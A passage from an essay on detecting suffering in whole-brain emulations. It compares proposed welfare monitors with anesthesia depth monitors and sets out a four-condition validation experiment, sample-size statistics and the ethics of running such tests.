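In large trials, the index did no better than a simple alarm on the dose of gas. The equivalent of that alarm for an emulation is a complete log of how long the emulation has run and everything its operators do to it, including every stimulus, parameter change and memory erasure. That log is enough to apply Sandberg's principle of analogy, which requires operators to consider whether the same treatment would hurt the original animal or person. They can do this without interpreting any simulated neurons. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg also suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

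An inspector could find most of the worst treatment in Emma's story in OpenMind's records and forbid it, because OpenMind deliberately induces her fear and her bereavements. The inspector would not need a monitor to conclude that repeatedly frightening a human-like mind is likely to make it suffer.

But the gas alarm works because anesthetists know, from many patients, roughly how much gas stops people from responding. Nobody would know how an altered emulation responds to ordinary treatment. The early Emma could also suffer because of badly set parameters, with no harmful stimulus to log. A monitor is therefore most useful for strange minds, where its human calibration is least reliable. For an emulation that closely copies a healthy adult, we could identify much of the suffering from the log and common sense.

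### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of the hardest problems in monitoring anesthesia would disappear with an emulated brain. A welfare monitor would not need to separate brain signals from muscle signals, because its operators could read any simulated neuron directly. They could also pause the emulation, change one thing and run it again from the same state, which nobody can do with a patient. If they doubted a reading, they could restore the emulation's outputs and ask it what it was experiencing, without waiting for a drug to wear off.

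Recomputing a bad hour from a saved snapshot means running the emulation through it again, and the second run may hurt as much as the first. Analyzing a stored recording presumably does not hurt, because the emulation is not running. However, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and recording only whether each one fired in each millisecond would take about 11 terabytes per simulated second before compression. The synapses would add far more. Operators would therefore be tempted to save occasional snapshots and recompute the rest on demand.

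A monitor's delay could be disastrous if the emulation runs fast. Some estimates suggest that emulations could eventually run up to a million times faster than a brain, although the cerebellum model ran 600 times slower than one. At a million times normal speed, a 30-second delay, typical of the bispectral index, would last nearly a year for the emulation. A human watching a screen would react too slowly, so the monitor would have to keep pace with simulated time and stop the emulation automatically. Stopping an emulation should be much safer than stopping an operation, because a patient's body cannot be paused.

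An emulation is harder to protect than a patient in other ways. In an operating room, the staff know they have given a paralyzing drug, and the patient can complain once it wears off. An operator could disable an emulation's speech with one software change, keep no record of it, and never undo it.

An emulation that has learned not to complain is worse off than one that cannot speak. A careful anesthetist knows that a paralyzed patient's silence is not evidence that the patient is well. But Bradley and Saad imagine that OpenMind would make sure Emma, if asked, said how happy she was to be filing taxes. Her users would hear what sounded like good evidence that she was well.

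Other signs may be missing too. A faster heart rate sometimes shows that a patient is conscious, but an emulation without a body has no heart rate, and one with a crude virtual body may have a misleading one. Calibration on human patients could also fail after a developer changes the emulated brain. Each change is like giving a patient a new drug, and the index has failed on several drugs that its designers did not test. Researchers could recalibrate after each change, but only if they still had a reliable way to find out what the emulation felt.

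### A validation experiment

Researchers could test a welfare monitor by adapting the study in which volunteers were awake, then awake and paralyzed, then sedated and paralyzed. This design is an extrapolation, since nobody has run such an experiment on an emulation. Researchers would start from a saved state of an emulation of one healthy adult and run it in four conditions.

| Condition | Outputs | Stimulus | Simulated anesthetic | Correct reading |
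|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | Unpleasant | No | Suffering, confirmed by the emulation's report |
| 2 | Cut | Unpleasant | No | Suffering |
| 3 | Cut | Unpleasant | Yes | No suffering, presumably |
| 4 | Cut | Neutral | No | No suffering |

Conditions 1 to 3 match the volunteers' three conditions. The researchers would train the monitor on conditions 1 and 3 only, as Halder and colleagues trained their classifiers on awake and sedated people. Condition 2 would then test whether the monitor misses suffering that the emulation cannot express. The researchers would add condition 4 because a monitor that detected only consciousness could pass the other three, since the emulation is conscious in conditions 1 and 2 and presumably unconscious in condition 3.

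The result depends on where the researchers cut the outputs. If they block only the final signals to the virtual voice and body, the simulated brain can go through exactly the same states in conditions 1 and 2, provided that its surroundings don't respond to its actions and it can't hear or feel them itself. A monitor that reads only the brain would then give the same reading both times and pass automatically. Such a cut can expose a monitor that reads the output signals, but not one that relies on activity in the areas that plan speech.

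A more invasive version would block the planning of speech and movement, or train the emulation not to complain. This would better test what a developer might do, but it would change the emulation's mind, so a report from condition 1 would no longer settle what the emulation feels in condition 2. The researchers could check by restoring the normal connections partway through a run and questioning the emulation immediately, much as Bajwa and colleagues woke sedated volunteers to ask about their experiences. They would rely on its memory of the last few moments, which is imperfect but far better than an interview after an erasure.

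Condition 3 has the same weakness as the volunteer study, where nobody could confirm that the sedated people were unconscious. Researchers could raise the simulated dose until the cortex was almost silent, but that would make the comparison easy again. They would learn more from testing several doses, including light ones, and drugs that act in different ways, because otherwise the monitor might just detect simulated propofol. Simulating the drugs would require the receptors and chemical signals that current models mostly omit. The strict version of AMP would also exclude a drugged emulation because it requires a drug-free human reference, though one of the looser versions allows references who have taken certain drugs.

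### How many runs it would take

The most important result is the miss rate in condition 2. By the rule of three, researchers need about 3,000 independent runs without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 case in 1,000. With one miss, they need about 4,700 runs in total, and with two, about 6,300.

Even that miss rate could leave a lot of suffering undetected. In the last stage of testing, OpenMind runs copies of Emma for about 10 billion subjective years. If only one hour in each of those years involved suffering, and the monitor missed one such hour in 1,000, it would miss 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years.

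Running 3,000 copies of one emulation would not satisfy the rule, because the runs would not be independent. Unless the simulation includes randomness, copies that start in the same state and receive the same stimulus will all do the same thing, so 3,000 of them provide only as much evidence as one. Varying the stimulus helps, but it doesn't show how the monitor performs on a different kind of brain. Testing a depth monitor on 3,000 copies of a person with an ordinary EEG would not have revealed that it could read 40 in someone like the Bern volunteer, who was fully awake.

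Statisticians use a standard correction for repeated measurements on the same subjects:

effective runs = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per emulated brain, and ρ measures how alike the results are for the same brain, from 0 (no more alike than for different brains) to 1 (identical). The table applies it to 3,000 runs without a miss, made up of 100 runs on each of 30 emulated people.

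| ρ | Effective runs | Highest miss rate still compatible with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 30 | About 10% |

Nobody knows ρ for a welfare monitor. Even if it were as low as 0.1, the experiment could not rule out a miss rate ten times higher than the target. More runs per person would help very little, because 30 people can never provide more than 300 effective runs when ρ is 0.1, so the researchers would need more people.

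Emulating more people would be expensive. Mapping a brain's connections destroys it, so researchers do it after death. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price one human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Emma would not provide variety, because OpenMind blended scans of thousands of volunteers into one brain to make her. Researchers could create variety by randomly altering an emulation's parameters, but the altered minds might fall outside the normal human range, and then nobody would know the monitor's correct reading for them.

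### The cost of the test cases

The experiment raises a moral problem that the volunteer study largely avoided. A run in condition 2 tests for misses only if the emulation really suffers, so 3,000 successful detections require 3,000 episodes of suffering, and condition 1 adds more. The strict form of AMP would prohibit the experiment because it forbids putting a digital mind into states that mark suffering. Saad and Bradley consider allowing limited suffering if the emulation has a worthwhile life and benefits from the suffering, and there is also a wider benefit. A test emulation would hardly qualify unless the monitor went on to protect it.

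Researchers could test the monitor with mild discomfort, such as an unpleasant noise or an itch, and keep each run short. This would validate the monitor only for mild discomfort. Terror and grief, which a monitor most needs to detect, might produce quite different activity.

The researchers could also ask for consent, as Schuller's team did. An emulation of a volunteer would remember agreeing to the experiment, but any suffering would be its own, so the researchers should ask it again once it was running. Bradley and Saad doubt that developers could obtain informed consent from an emulation they must deceive and reshape. A research team that did neither would be in a better position to ask, and would have to accept a refusal.

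Ending a run raises another problem, because Bradley and Saad consider deleting an emulated person a serious wrong in most cases. Storing 3,000 copies avoids deletion only as long as someone maintains them.

A sequential design would reduce the harm, because exposing a bad monitor takes far fewer runs than certifying a good one. If a monitor misses 10% of cases, 30 independent runs have a 96% chance of catching at least one miss. Ten volunteers were enough to show that the bispectral index can fall into the surgical range in a conscious person. The researchers could begin with 30 brief, mild runs on different emulated people, stop at the first miss, and continue to stronger stimuli only if the monitor had caught every case. Most poor monitors would fail before the tests caused severe suffering.
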